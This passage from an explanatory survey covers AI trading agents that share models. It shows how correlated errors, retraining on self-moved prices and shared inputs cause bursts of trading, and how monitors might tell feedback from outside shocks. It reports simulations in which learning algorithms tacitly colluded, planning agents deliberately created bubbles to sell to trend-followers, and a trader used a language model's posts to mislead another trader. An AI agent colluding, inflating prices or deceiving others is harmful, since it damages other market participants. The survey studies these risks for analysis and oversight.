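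The studies of all four markets also rely partly on what language models write about their own reasoning. In DX Terminal Pro, this writing supplied the figures on how often agents considered fees, and in the forecasting game it is the main evidence that Gemini-3-Flash was predicting the other agents' forecasts. Anand and colleagues used it to identify what investors expected of each other, and Struski and colleagues used it to compare waiting with trading. The trades themselves are better evidence because, as Struski and colleagues caution, the written reasoning may not reflect what actually drives a decision.

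Like the DX agents, Robinhood's agents see shared market data and can buy in the hope of reselling at a higher price. But shares have earnings, most orders come from other traders, and by default a person approves each trade, so a rush should be harder to start. The models are also newer than those Saxena and colleagues tested, and in that study even models from the same company could behave in opposite ways. OpenAI's o3 formed a bubble in every run, while its GPT-5 Mini formed none, at least until it traded with other models that did.

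## Agents that share a model: acting alike without reacting to each other

The classical models of market feedback describe people and simple programs. Applying them to a large population of AI agents usually means assuming that individual mistakes are independent and so mostly cancel out, that decision rules stay fixed or change only in ways the models already describe, that nobody plans around the feedback, and that traders who act alike without any news have copied each other. All four assumptions can fail when agents share a language model, a prompt or a data feed.

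### How many independent agents a thousand agents are worth

Suppose each of N agents makes an error with variance σ<sup>2</sup>, and the errors of any two agents have correlation r. To find the variance of their average error, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by N<sup>2</sup>. There are N variances of σ<sup>2</sup> and N(N − 1) covariances of rσ<sup>2</sup>, so

variance of the average = σ<sup>2</sup>(1 − r)/N + rσ<sup>2</sup>

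As the population size N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the variance cannot fall below the second term, which does not depend on N.

With N<sub>eff</sub> fully independent agents, the variance would be σ<sup>2</sup>/N<sub>eff</sub>. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

N<sub>eff</sub> = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, N<sub>eff</sub> is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. It is also about 10 for a million agents with the same correlation, because N<sub>eff</sub> cannot exceed 1/r.

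Suppose each of the 1,000 agents buys or sells one share with equal probability. If they choose independently, purchases and sales typically differ by about 32 shares. If shared errors give their choices a correlation of 0.1, the typical difference is about 318, even though no agent has seen another's trade. Shared errors produce large swings in a population of any size, without the extra assumption about crowd-following that Lux and Alfarano identified in herding models. But they don't explain why swings come in bursts unless the errors last for a while.

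### How alike the models are

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested whether agents make independent errors, using 15 small and medium-sized models. They asked teams of identical agents to estimate quantities that nobody could look up, and collected 2.5 million answers before the agents communicated. Across questions, the errors of two copies of the same model typically correlated at 0.91. A team of 30 was therefore worth about 1.1 independent agents, and averaging its answers typically reduced the error by only 1.7%.

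This kind of similarity is easy to miss. On any single question, the agents' answers varied independently around their model's usual answer, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03, so an observer would have seen ordinary disagreement. The shared error became visible only over many questions, because the centre of the agents' answers was repeatedly wrong.

Fortuna and Bertalanič then let the agents read each other's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread within teams had fallen by 93%, but the shared error had barely changed. An observer who saw only the final answers might have blamed the debate for an error the agents shared before it began.

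Using different models helps less than one might expect. In the same study, the errors of different models still had a correlation of 0.59. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would be expected to happen less than once if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77.

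| Agents | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Most that any number of agents could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 30 agents on different models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 9 judges from 7 families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 forecasters from 3 companies (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

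The classical assumption that forecasters are independent was already wrong for people, and language models make it even less accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts typical correlations between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, which limits even a huge human crowd to the equivalent of 3 to 10 independent forecasters.

These figures come from answers to questions, and agents' trades are probably less alike than their answers. Agents have different holdings and different instructions from their owners, which may be why agents running the same model in DX Terminal Pro often took opposite sides of the market.

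### The same model in good and bad information

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, directly measured how similar language models' trading decisions were. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied in price trend, volatility, analyst views and the gap between price and fundamental value. They estimated how strongly each model's trades responded to that gap, subtracted that response, and compared what was left across models.

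More capable models had more similar remainders. Across the 21 possible pairs, a pair's average score on general ability tests strongly predicted the correlation between its remainders, but having the same developer made no significant difference. Adding more models could not reduce the variance of the average remainder below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. This implies a correlation of about 0.48, so averaging any number of such models would reduce the variance no more than averaging about two independent ones would.

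The measure probably overstates how alike separate agents would be. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per scenario, which removes much of the randomness in individual decisions. They also subtracted only the response to the price gap, so a sensible shared response to a trend or an analyst's view counts as correlated behaviour. Capable models may look more alike partly because they interpret the scenarios better. The 21 pairs also come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs, and the statistical evidence is weaker than 21 separate observations would provide.

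Acting alike can also be useful. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which a share's fundamental value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the value more closely as they replaced more of the random traders with language-model agents. With only language-model agents, the average gap between price and value ranged from about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which responded more cautiously to mispricing.

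Every agent then received eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. Depending on the model, 42 to 68% of orders moved the price towards fundamental value, compared with all orders under mixed commentary. With only language-model agents in the market, the average gap between price and value reached five to seven times its level with random traders alone.

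Agents that share a model can push a price away from an asset's value without an amplifying loop. If the value is $120 and every agent believes it is $87, they all sell whenever the price is above $87, and the price settles near there. Their reactions stabilize the price, but around the wrong value. Weakening those reactions would slow the fall without correcting the error.

The experiment is an extreme case, because real commentary is rarely unanimous. It also partly tested whether the agents follow instructions, since the commentary told them to trade on the lower estimate. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times.

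### What a mixture of models can and cannot fix

Ross and colleagues divide the remainder into a part shared by agents on the same model family, a part all agents share because of their surroundings, and a part specific to each agent. Suppose the variances of these parts are 3, 1 and 6. If a large population all uses one family, the correlation between two agents is (3 + 1)/10, or 0.4. If the population is split equally among five families with unrelated errors, the family part's average contribution falls from 3 to 0.6, and the average correlation drops to (0.6 + 1)/10, or 0.16.

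If all the agents read the same false story, the variance of the part they all share rises from 1 to 11. The table gives the effective number of independent agents in a very large population.

| | One model family | Five equal families |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary news | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| The same false story for everyone | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Mixing models more than doubles the effective number of independent agents on ordinary days but adds little when the information they share is wrong. The gain would be smaller with real models, because errors are correlated across model families.

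When agents use different models, most orders may also come from agents that share one model. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families. When a layoff announcement came with explanatory text, agents on Mistral's model took 74.7% of their opportunities to trade, compared with 14.0% without the text. Their share of orders in that round rose from 17.5% to 57.4%.

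That does not necessarily make the orders much less diverse. If the other two families split the remaining orders evenly, the effective number of families (one divided by the sum of their squared shares) falls only from 2.7 to 2.4. The bigger change was in which model's mistakes reached the market, which a count of installed models would not have shown.

### Learning from prices the model has already moved

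Lux and Marchesi's traders switch between fixed strategies. A language model's developer, however, can retrain it, and the new training data may include prices that earlier versions helped to move. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews research on this cycle, known as performative prediction, in which a model's predictions change the world and therefore the data used to train the next model.

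Suppose a share is worth $100, but a widely used model values it at $110. The funds that rely on the model buy until the price reaches $106, which is 60% of the way from $100 to the model's estimate. Judged against that price, the model was wrong by only $4, though its real error is $10. If the next version learns from that price, it values the share at $106. If its users also move the price 60% of the way from $100 to its estimate, the price becomes $103.60, and the version after that starts with an error of $3.60. At this rate, the error takes five rounds of retraining to fall below $1. If users moved the price all the way to the estimate each time, the error would never shrink.

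On any one day, the funds in this example act alike because of a common cause. Over several versions of the model, there is also feedback, because trades affect prices, prices become training data, and that data shapes later trades. Anand and colleagues' trial-and-error investors went through a similar process during training.

This kind of feedback need not make a market unstable, though a stable price can still be wrong. In *Performative Market Making*, Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025) show mathematically how prices can come to conform to the models traders use. They also prove that a stable state exists in which no trader has a reason to look for a new strategy.

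When a provider replaces a model, every agent that uses it may get a new decision rule at the same moment. Suppose the agents on one model manage $1 billion. The old version kept 60% of the money in shares, and the new one keeps 55%. At their next check, the agents sell $50 million of shares, even with no news or price move. As with other shared signals, a monitor that sees only the timing of the trades could mistake this for agents reacting to each other.

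Such an update comes from outside if it is a routine release that would have happened whatever the market did, but it is a delayed response to trading if the provider made it to fix a fault exposed by last week's losses.

### An estimate of 18 to 54%

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, combine shared errors and retraining in one formula. They define a coupling

φρβ/λ′

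where φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is the similarity of their signals, β is the strength with which prices feed back into fundamental value, and λ′ is price impact. Losses in a crash are then larger by a factor of

1/(1 − coupling)

which has the same form as the multiplier for a feedback loop.

Their estimates are 0.70 for φ, 0.60 for ρ, 0.28 for β and 0.15 to 0.35 for the coupling. The factor is therefore between 1.18 and 1.54, which makes crash losses 18 to 54% larger than they would be without AI.

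In Meng and Chen's model, amplification requires feedback as well as similar signals. If β is zero, the amplification factor in the formula is exactly 1, however similar the signals are. Shared errors then add to the variance of prices without being amplified.

The numbers are much less reliable, starting with the adoption share. Meng and Chen infer it from the growing similarity of investment portfolios in the quarterly reports that large US managers file with the regulator. Their theory predicts that AI adoption makes portfolios more alike, so this similarity can't also serve as independent evidence for that prediction.

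Portfolios can also converge when nobody trades. Suppose two funds each hold 10% of their money in the same technology company and 1% in each of 90 other companies, with a different 90 for each fund. Meng and Chen use cosine similarity, which is 0 for portfolios with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. The two funds have a similarity of 0.53. If the technology company's share price triples and the other prices stay the same, the similarity rises to 0.91. Index investing has a comparable effect.

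Meng and Chen control for index investing and very large companies when they test whether managers inclined towards technology converged more. These controls make it more plausible that AI contributed to the trend, but portfolio similarity still doesn't measure how many institutions use AI. In their simulation, adoption settled at a share of about 0.41. With the other values unchanged, the extra losses would be roughly 10 to 25% at that share and 4 to 11% at a share of 0.20.

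The feedback estimate has a similar weakness. Meng and Chen estimate β from how long gaps between price and fundamental value last. They concede that ordinary learning and common shocks would also prolong these gaps, so the true β could be well below 0.28.

It is also puzzling that the coupling grows as price impact falls, which happens because λ′ is in the denominator. Lower price impact means a deeper market, in which a given sale moves the price less. In the forced-selling loop that Garcia Seuma measured, lower impact weakened the feedback. Meng and Chen describe the fall in λ′ as a loss of market depth, which contradicts their definition of λ′ as inverse depth. Their prediction that risk accelerates as adoption grows depends partly on this term.

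Their comparison of returns in calm and stressed markets is more useful than the headline figure. If institutions lose money together because their signals are alike, their returns should stay about equally close in both conditions. If forced selling causes the losses, returns should spread out under stress, because institutions reach their borrowing limits at different times. Among AI-using institutions, the variance of the differences in returns was 1.08 times as large in stressed quarters as in calm ones, not a statistically significant change. For other institutions, the ratio was 1.41. This fits shared signals, but quarterly data with few crises can't rule out much.

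### Agents that exploit the feedback

In the classical models, a trader may follow a trend but does not take into account how other traders will respond to its orders. Learning agents can end up acting as though they take those responses into account.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a few speculators, each run by a Q-learning algorithm, know what an asset is worth. Each earns more by trading aggressively on this knowledge, but aggressive trading moves the price towards the true value and reduces everyone's profits, so a cartel would trade more cautiously. Without communicating, the algorithms came to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition.

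They reached this result in two ways. When outside orders were small and prices were slow to reflect value, the algorithms learned a price trigger. They traded cautiously while the price stayed near its expected level, and aggressively after it moved too far. An algorithm that traded aggressively before then would move the price and suffer from the others' response, which is feedback between agents. A large outside order could presumably set off the same response, even if every algorithm had been trading cautiously.

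When outside orders were large, the algorithms became cautious for another reason. An aggressive strategy sometimes lost money because it coincided with an unlucky outside order, and the algorithm then stopped using it. Cautious strategies had fewer bad outcomes, so the algorithm kept using them. The same hot stove effect made Anand and colleagues' investors withdraw too often. The algorithms all made the same mistake, without punishing one another, because they learned in the same way from similarly noisy payoffs.

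*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that this happened at low and high levels of outside trading but not in between. Both mechanisms made the market less liquid and prices less informative, so one could not tell from market quality alone which mechanism was operating. All the speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues describe as helpful but not necessary for either result.

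Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself reports none. The objection is strongest for the unlucky-strategy mechanism, where the algorithms neither threaten nor respond to each other. The price trigger is closer to what a cartel does, because the others' expected response deters each algorithm from deviating.

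In a follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the algorithms could plan, and the market also included trend-followers. The algorithms learned to buy together after good news, let the trend-followers push the price up further, and then sell to them.

Human traders would find such a scheme hard to sustain. Once the price is far above value, each participant wants to sell before the others. If no bubble forms, it is hard to punish those who didn't help create one. The algorithms overcame both problems with a more elaborate set of price triggers. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and made the market more fragile. According to Goldstein, algorithms without planning did not behave this way.

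Suppose trend-followers create a feedback loop with a gain of 0.8, so that a $1 push eventually raises the price by $5. In a classical model, someone still has to make the first push. An agent that plans ahead has a reason to make it because the loop will amplify it. News may still prompt the push, but the strength of the loop determines whether it is worthwhile. An analyst who measured the gain but assumed that pushes would keep arriving at their old rate would underestimate the next burst.

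*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a learning trader controlled a language model's posts on a simulated social network. The trader learned to mislead another trader that followed online sentiment, and the first trader's profit rose by about 50%.

The simulations show that planning agents can learn to exploit a loop, but they don't show how often agents would do so in practice. An algorithm learns from the payoffs it receives, and a real market has many more participants, changing rivals and fewer chances to repeat the same situation. Goldstein considers simulations like these quite credible guides to real markets because an algorithm can't distinguish a laboratory from a real market, but its behaviour can still differ between the two.

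### Less imitation, more similarity

The last premise is that traders become alike by copying each other. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on their private information and followed the crowd less than people do, although some changes to the set-up led them to herd.

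Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could therefore mean fewer bubbles, which would follow if imitation were the main danger. But herding experiments of this kind give each participant a separate private clue, which by design removes much of the common cause of similar behavior. Agents in a real market read the same news, often with the same model, so they can make the same mistake even if they ignore each other.

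Agents may also act alike because they copy a shared source. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites a study in which models repeated analysts' ratings that appeared in their instructions. If a thousand agents repeat the same rating this way, they are copying the analyst rather than each other.

A standard measure of herding counts how often investors take the same side of a trade beyond what chance would produce. None of the studies in that survey had applied such a measure to live trading by AI agents, and the measure cannot separate imitation from a common cause.

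### A third kind of cause, or an outside shock?

One could treat a common cause as another exogenous shock, since it passes the test for an outside order. If a thousand agents sell because they have all misread the same headline, each would have sold whatever the others did. Meng and Chen model the shared error this way, as random noise that arrives from outside and reaches every AI trader at once.

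On this view, a misread headline is an outside event that affects many traders, and amplifiers determine the size of the market's response, so no new category is necessary. Danielsson (2024) similarly treats common data as one of several ways AI worsens existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and scarce liquidity.

The argument for a third category is that the same headline can produce swings of different sizes even when agents don't react to each other. For the 1,000 agents whose choices have a correlation of 0.1, the typical surplus of purchases or sales is 318 shares. If they had read the same headline with independent errors, the surplus would typically have been 32. The difference comes from correlated policies, meaning decision rules that give similar outputs for the same input. Unlike a shock, which is an event, these policies are a lasting property of the population.

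Financial economists already make a similar distinction. Ross and colleagues describe a standard list of risks to the whole financial system that separates contagion, where trouble spreads from one institution to another, from common exposure, where one shock hits many institutions at once. The list also includes imbalances that build up inside the system, such as borrowing or crowded positions. Supporters of a third category can point to the separate entry for common exposure, though opponents can reply that its definition still begins with a shock.

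The shared model may also depend on the market. If its developer retrains it every month on market prices, it is an outside influence in a study of a single day but part of the system in a study of a year.

It is reasonable to call a common cause exogenous when asking what started a move, but that label is a poor guide to making the next move smaller. An analyst who attributes the agents' selling to outside news will conclude that the agents could have done nothing about it, while one who attributes it to feedback will try to stop them from reacting to each other. Both will overlook the option of changing how many agents use the same model to interpret the news.

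## Does the distinction hold in shared systems other than markets?

AI agents also share computing services, online marketplaces and forums, where activity can come in bursts too. An analyst can tell whether a burst came from inside or outside such a system only if four conditions are met. The participants must read and change some shared state, because otherwise one participant's actions cannot affect another's. The analyst must define the system's boundary. The records must show when each action took place, since a reaction comes after its cause, and they must include some information about what arrived from outside.

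The record of outside inputs matters because, as with trades, outside events and internal feedback can produce the same total activity. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) points out that a burst can come from a temporary rise in outside events or in the branching ratio, the average number of further events that one event triggers. Suppose a forum gets 100 posts an hour, of which 20 have outside causes, and the branching ratio is 0.8. If activity doubles to 200 posts, the outside posts may have doubled to 40, or the ratio may have risen to 0.9. The paper proposes giving both explanations equally flexible models and using the data to choose between them. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't replace the missing record of outside inputs.

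Markets also have the advantage of a price, a single number that every trader sees and any trade can move. An analyst can measure an order's effect and the reaction to it in the same unit, as Garcia Seuma did in estimating the loop of forced crypto sales in dollars. A falling price also makes an asset cheaper, which can attract buyers and stop the fall. Other systems may have neither feature. For example, forum posts have no common unit of size and members see different posts, while a website that slows down doesn't attract more users as a result.

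### Computing services: overload that outlasts its cause

A program that gets no answer from a server in time usually sends its request again. Retries help with brief faults, but they add work when a server is already overloaded. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes metastable failures, in which an overload continues after its trigger has gone because the system's response to the overload keeps creating more work.

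In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues extended this account and looked for real cases. In their introductory example, a server can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Interference from background work cuts its capacity to 600, so some requests time out. Retries then raise the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so the overload continues.

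If every request timed out and each sender retried once, we would expect a load of 1,400, half of it feedback. The server would be processing requests whose senders had stopped waiting. It could recover unaided only if users sent fewer than 500 new requests per second, because the doubled load would then be within its capacity. Between 500 and 1,000, it works normally until something disturbs it. Operators often run services in this vulnerable range because it is more efficient.

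In a market loop with a constant gain below 1, the reactions to a shock eventually die out. A server's feedback can instead grow with its load, because the server causes almost no retries while it keeps up with its work but can cause many once it falls behind. Average feedback over a quiet month would therefore be a poor guide to the risk of a collapse.

Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, including at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the previous decade. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs triggered about 45% of the cases in their table, and load spikes played a part in about 35%. Retries sustained more than half of the cases. Because the researchers searched for incidents with a self-sustaining effect, these figures don't show how often feedback contributes to outages generally.

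An AWS outage in October 2025 shows that the trigger and the amplifier can be clearly distinct. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a timing error between two automated programs left DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use, without a working internet address late on 19 October. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 am the next day.

Meanwhile, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost many of its leases, the temporary records it needs before it can start new virtual machines on a server. It tried to renew them, but there were so many that renewals timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. The system made no progress until engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of its machines, which they began doing at 4:14 am. It had renewed every lease by 5:28 am, three hours after the original fault ended.

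A problem can also outlast its trigger without feedback. The same outage left a backlog of network updates, which delayed connections for new virtual machines until 10:36 am. A backlog like this shrinks as long as the system processes updates faster than new ones arrive, whereas in the lease system, waiting created more work.

As in markets, whether a cause counts as internal or external depends on where the monitor draws the system's boundary. The missing address was an outside shock to the lease system, but someone monitoring all of AWS would call the whole episode internal.

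Companies can often reconstruct such triggers in detail. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces an outage on 12 November 2026 to a hidden software defect and three conditions that exposed it. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved to the affected servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says these conditions would have been harmless without the defect.

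The distinction between trigger and amplifier carries over well. Huang and colleagues also separate organic load, which comes from users, from the total load including retries. If every program marked its retries, an operator could calculate retries' share of the load directly, which is rarely possible with trades. But neither Huang and colleagues' table of incidents nor AWS's report gives that share, and there seems to be no general estimate for real outages. Researchers have concentrated on when a service can get stuck. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines which queue sizes, request rates and retry rules allow it. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues combine models and simulations to predict when a particular service is vulnerable.

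### Online attention: the shape of a burst

An online video can gain viewers because earlier viewers share it. Crane and Sornette (2008) tracked the daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function of a social system*. They used a Hawkes process, a model of self-triggering events that researchers also fit to trades.

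As with price jumps, activity in the model fades with exponent 1 − θ after an outside shock and 1 − 2θ after a burst that grew from within, where θ sets how quickly direct reactions fade. Crane and Sornette add a third case, in which viewers seldom pass a video on and interest after an outside shock fades faster, with exponent 1 + θ.

About 90% of the videos either had little activity or had views that looked random. Crane and Sornette sorted the other 500,000 or so by the share of views that fell on the busiest day, then measured how quickly views declined. The last column below shows what the exponents for that decline mean in practice.

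| Type of burst | Share of views on the busiest day | Predicted exponent | Most common measured exponent | Daily views on day 10 after the peak, compared with day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, little sharing | 80% or more | 1 + θ | 1.4 | 4% |
| Outside shock, much sharing | 20 to 80% | 1 − θ | 0.6 | 25% |
| Growth through sharing | 20% or less | 1 − 2θ | 0.2 | 63% |

A θ of 0.4 fits all three exponents. The sorting guarantees part of this result, because a video that got 80% of its views in one day must have lost its audience quickly. But it doesn't guarantee that one value of θ will fit every group. Crane and Sornette also found that views climbed before the peak mainly for videos with the slowest decline, as the model predicts.

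The exponents are more certain than the classification of growth as internal or external. Crane and Sornette's example of internal growth is searches for a Harry Potter film, which rose before its release and faded at a similar pace afterwards. But studios set a film's release date in advance and advertise it, so marketing may explain much of the rise. Feedback can also look like an outside shock, for example if YouTube features a video because its views are rising.

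Bursts in other shared systems therefore have the same shapes as bursts in markets, and those shapes are similarly hard to interpret. *Response Functions to Critical Shocks in Social Sciences* describes inside and outside effects as "intimately entangled" most of the time.

Crane and Sornette sort videos into classes without estimating what share of views came from sharing. *The Dynamics of Book Sales* infers from a similarly slow decline that chains of recommendations matter more than the direct effects of news and advertising, but it doesn't give a percentage for either. Other researchers have since applied related models to digital platforms, as *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) notes. Fitting such a model can give a branching ratio, though with the same risk of bias as in markets.

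### A marketplace where agents cannot follow each other

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where some AI agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers search among 300 businesses, exchange messages, receive offers and pay.

The shopping agents strongly favoured whichever offer came first. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted it 60 to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although for GPT-4.1 it was as low as 4.5-fold in one setting.

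Longer lists of options led to worse purchases. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may compare offers more carefully.

If one business always answered first, most agents might buy from it because their models share a preference for the first offer. Its sales would look like a rush, but that preference would be the common cause of the purchases, and no agent would have followed another.

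The market was also static, so agents did not learn from earlier purchases, and one customer's choice did not make the same choice more attractive to the next. Because the design essentially excluded feedback between customers, we cannot use the experiment to estimate how large that feedback would be in a marketplace with reviews, sales rankings or limited stock. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses might start competing on speed instead of quality, which would be feedback, but they did not test this.

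### Moltbook and the people behind the agents

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has a shared state and exact times for every post. But it has no record of outside inputs, because owners can privately tell their agents what to write. A security flaw also let people post directly as any agent (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed.

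Li tried to detect human steering from the timing of posts. The software that runs the agents wakes them at regular intervals of at least four hours, and Li assumes that prompts from people break this rhythm. Li scores each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3.

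Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classifies the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

These percentages do not reliably separate inside causes from outside ones. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random on one in five visits would score about 0.9 without any human involvement. If it posts mainly when it finds a lively discussion, its posts bunch together and the score can exceed 1. Li's method would then misclassify feedback between agents as human steering. Conversely, a person who sends prompts on a regular schedule can make an agent look autonomous. The agents Li counts as autonomous made a median of 11.3 posts a day, which is hard to reconcile with at least four hours between visits.

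Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, which Li takes as confirmation that people were steering them. But Li also writes that agents with regular timing resumed before human operators returned, so the check is hard to interpret.

Six themes on Moltbook attracted wide attention, including a crustacean religion and hostility towards humans. Li found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent, but could classify only four of the first posters from the timing of their posts. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, a random sample of four would include no autonomous agents about half the time. Human prompting is still a plausible explanation for the themes, but this result adds little support for it.

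The comments show how a hidden operator's activity can look like feedback. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in Li's initial sample, almost all on one day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. A Hawkes model could easily treat such comments as reactions to each other, but Li attributes them to one operator's script. The comments were unusually varied, however, so there may have been several operators.

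Some swings on Moltbook came from the platform itself. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that strict changes to the platform's instructions altered agents' behaviour overnight, and it attributes shifts in posting volume, comment rates and spam to such changes. The agents kept their flattering tone and similar vocabulary, which the paper attributes to the underlying models. Both effects can occur without agents reacting to one another.

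There is also some evidence that they do react. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that early hostile posts led to more conflict in later replies. But an owner pleased with a popular post might prompt the agent to write more, and a provocative topic could cause both the early hostility and the later conflict.

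Chains of reactions were probably short. *Interaction Theater* (2026) found that only 5.0% of comments replied to other comments, though that figure leaves out comments on another agent's post, which are also reactions. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that 4 million posts and 19 million comments by AI agents showed many of the same statistical regularities as human communities. Like heavy tails in markets, those regularities aren't enough to identify their cause.

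Nobody appears to have estimated what share of activity comes from feedback on Moltbook or in any other social network of AI agents. *Fast Response or Silence* uses the idea behind the Hawkes model to interpret how quickly agents reply, but it does not claim that the forum follows a Hawkes process.

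## What a monitor must record to tell the causes apart

Suppose 1,000 AI agents buy the same token within ten minutes. The timing of the purchases can be consistent with feedback among the agents, an outside shock or a common cause, as it can with older trading algorithms.

Economists face a similar difficulty when they ask whether pupils influence their classmates. A class may do well because its pupils copy each other's habits or because they all have a good teacher. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described the reflection problem, which *Weak Identification in Peer Effects Estimation* (2025) explains as the difficulty of separating the effect of what peers do from the effect of what they are like. *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) adds that researchers can generally identify peer influence only if something from outside changes what the peers do. A monitor of AI agents has an advantage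 because a software agent can face the same decision twice.

### What each cause predicts

| | Feedback between agents | Outside shock | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Purchases follow earlier ones that the buyers could see, and often speed up | Purchases start soon after the event, whether or not anyone else has bought | Purchases start when a shared input, schedule or model changes |
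| Price feed frozen at its level before the burst | Most purchases disappear | Most remain, if the news arrived by another route | Most remain, unless the feed itself was the common cause |
| Agents cannot see one another's trades | Only the purchases that would have started the burst remain | The burst remains | The burst remains |
| Agents receive different models or instructions | The burst may continue, if the new ones also follow rising prices | Most agents still buy | Most agents stop buying |

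Freezing the price feed separates feedback from the other two causes, but to separate those two from each other, the monitor has to change the model or the instructions.

Freezing the price feed can also mislead a monitor. If a fault in the feed showed every agent the same false price, freezing it would remove the purchases even though no agent had reacted to another. A frozen feed also hides outside news. The bitcoin traders in Bai's study were mostly racing to respond to the price on Binance, so a frozen price would have stopped them too. When other markets affect the price, the monitor should remove only the agents' own effect from the feed. If a token rose from $10.00 to $10.50 and the agents' purchases account for 20 cents of that, the edited feed should show $10.30. The 20 cents is an uncertain estimate of price impact.

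The rule that decides what agents are shown can be a common cause that nobody notices. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from the group behind DX Terminal Pro, in which agents trade crypto perpetual futures. Each agent saw a short list that included the three contracts whose prices had risen most. Agents chose contracts just above the cut-off 1.75 times as often as those just below it, although market conditions were nearly the same on both sides. Most accounts held simulated money, so their purchases couldn't have pushed a contract onto the list. A monitor who logged prices but not the list would have seen many agents choose the same contracts and been unable to tell why.

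### Comparing inputs and rerunning decisions

The easiest test uses only logs. The monitor saves everything each agent received before each decision, then compares agents that had the same news, prices and holdings but saw different amounts of recent buying. If 30% of the agents that saw heavy buying also bought, compared with 10% of those that saw little, feedback is a plausible explanation. But agents that saw heavy buying usually looked later, and something else may have changed by then. The comparison also can't correct for anything missing from the logs, such as a private message from an owner.

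The next test is to give each agent exactly the same input again and see how often its decision changes. Barton and colleagues did this with 280 recorded situations in which the model had to choose a trade. Over three tries, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in about 90 to 95%. A single rerun of one agent's purchase would therefore be very weak evidence of why it bought.

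These figures depend on the number of tries and on what counts as "the same". *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that picks one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. It gives the same answer on every try in 73% of cases with three tries, but in only about 43% with eight. In the paper's records of one agent handling data problems, the final decision was the same on every try in 84% of cases, but the sequence of tools was the same in only 26%.

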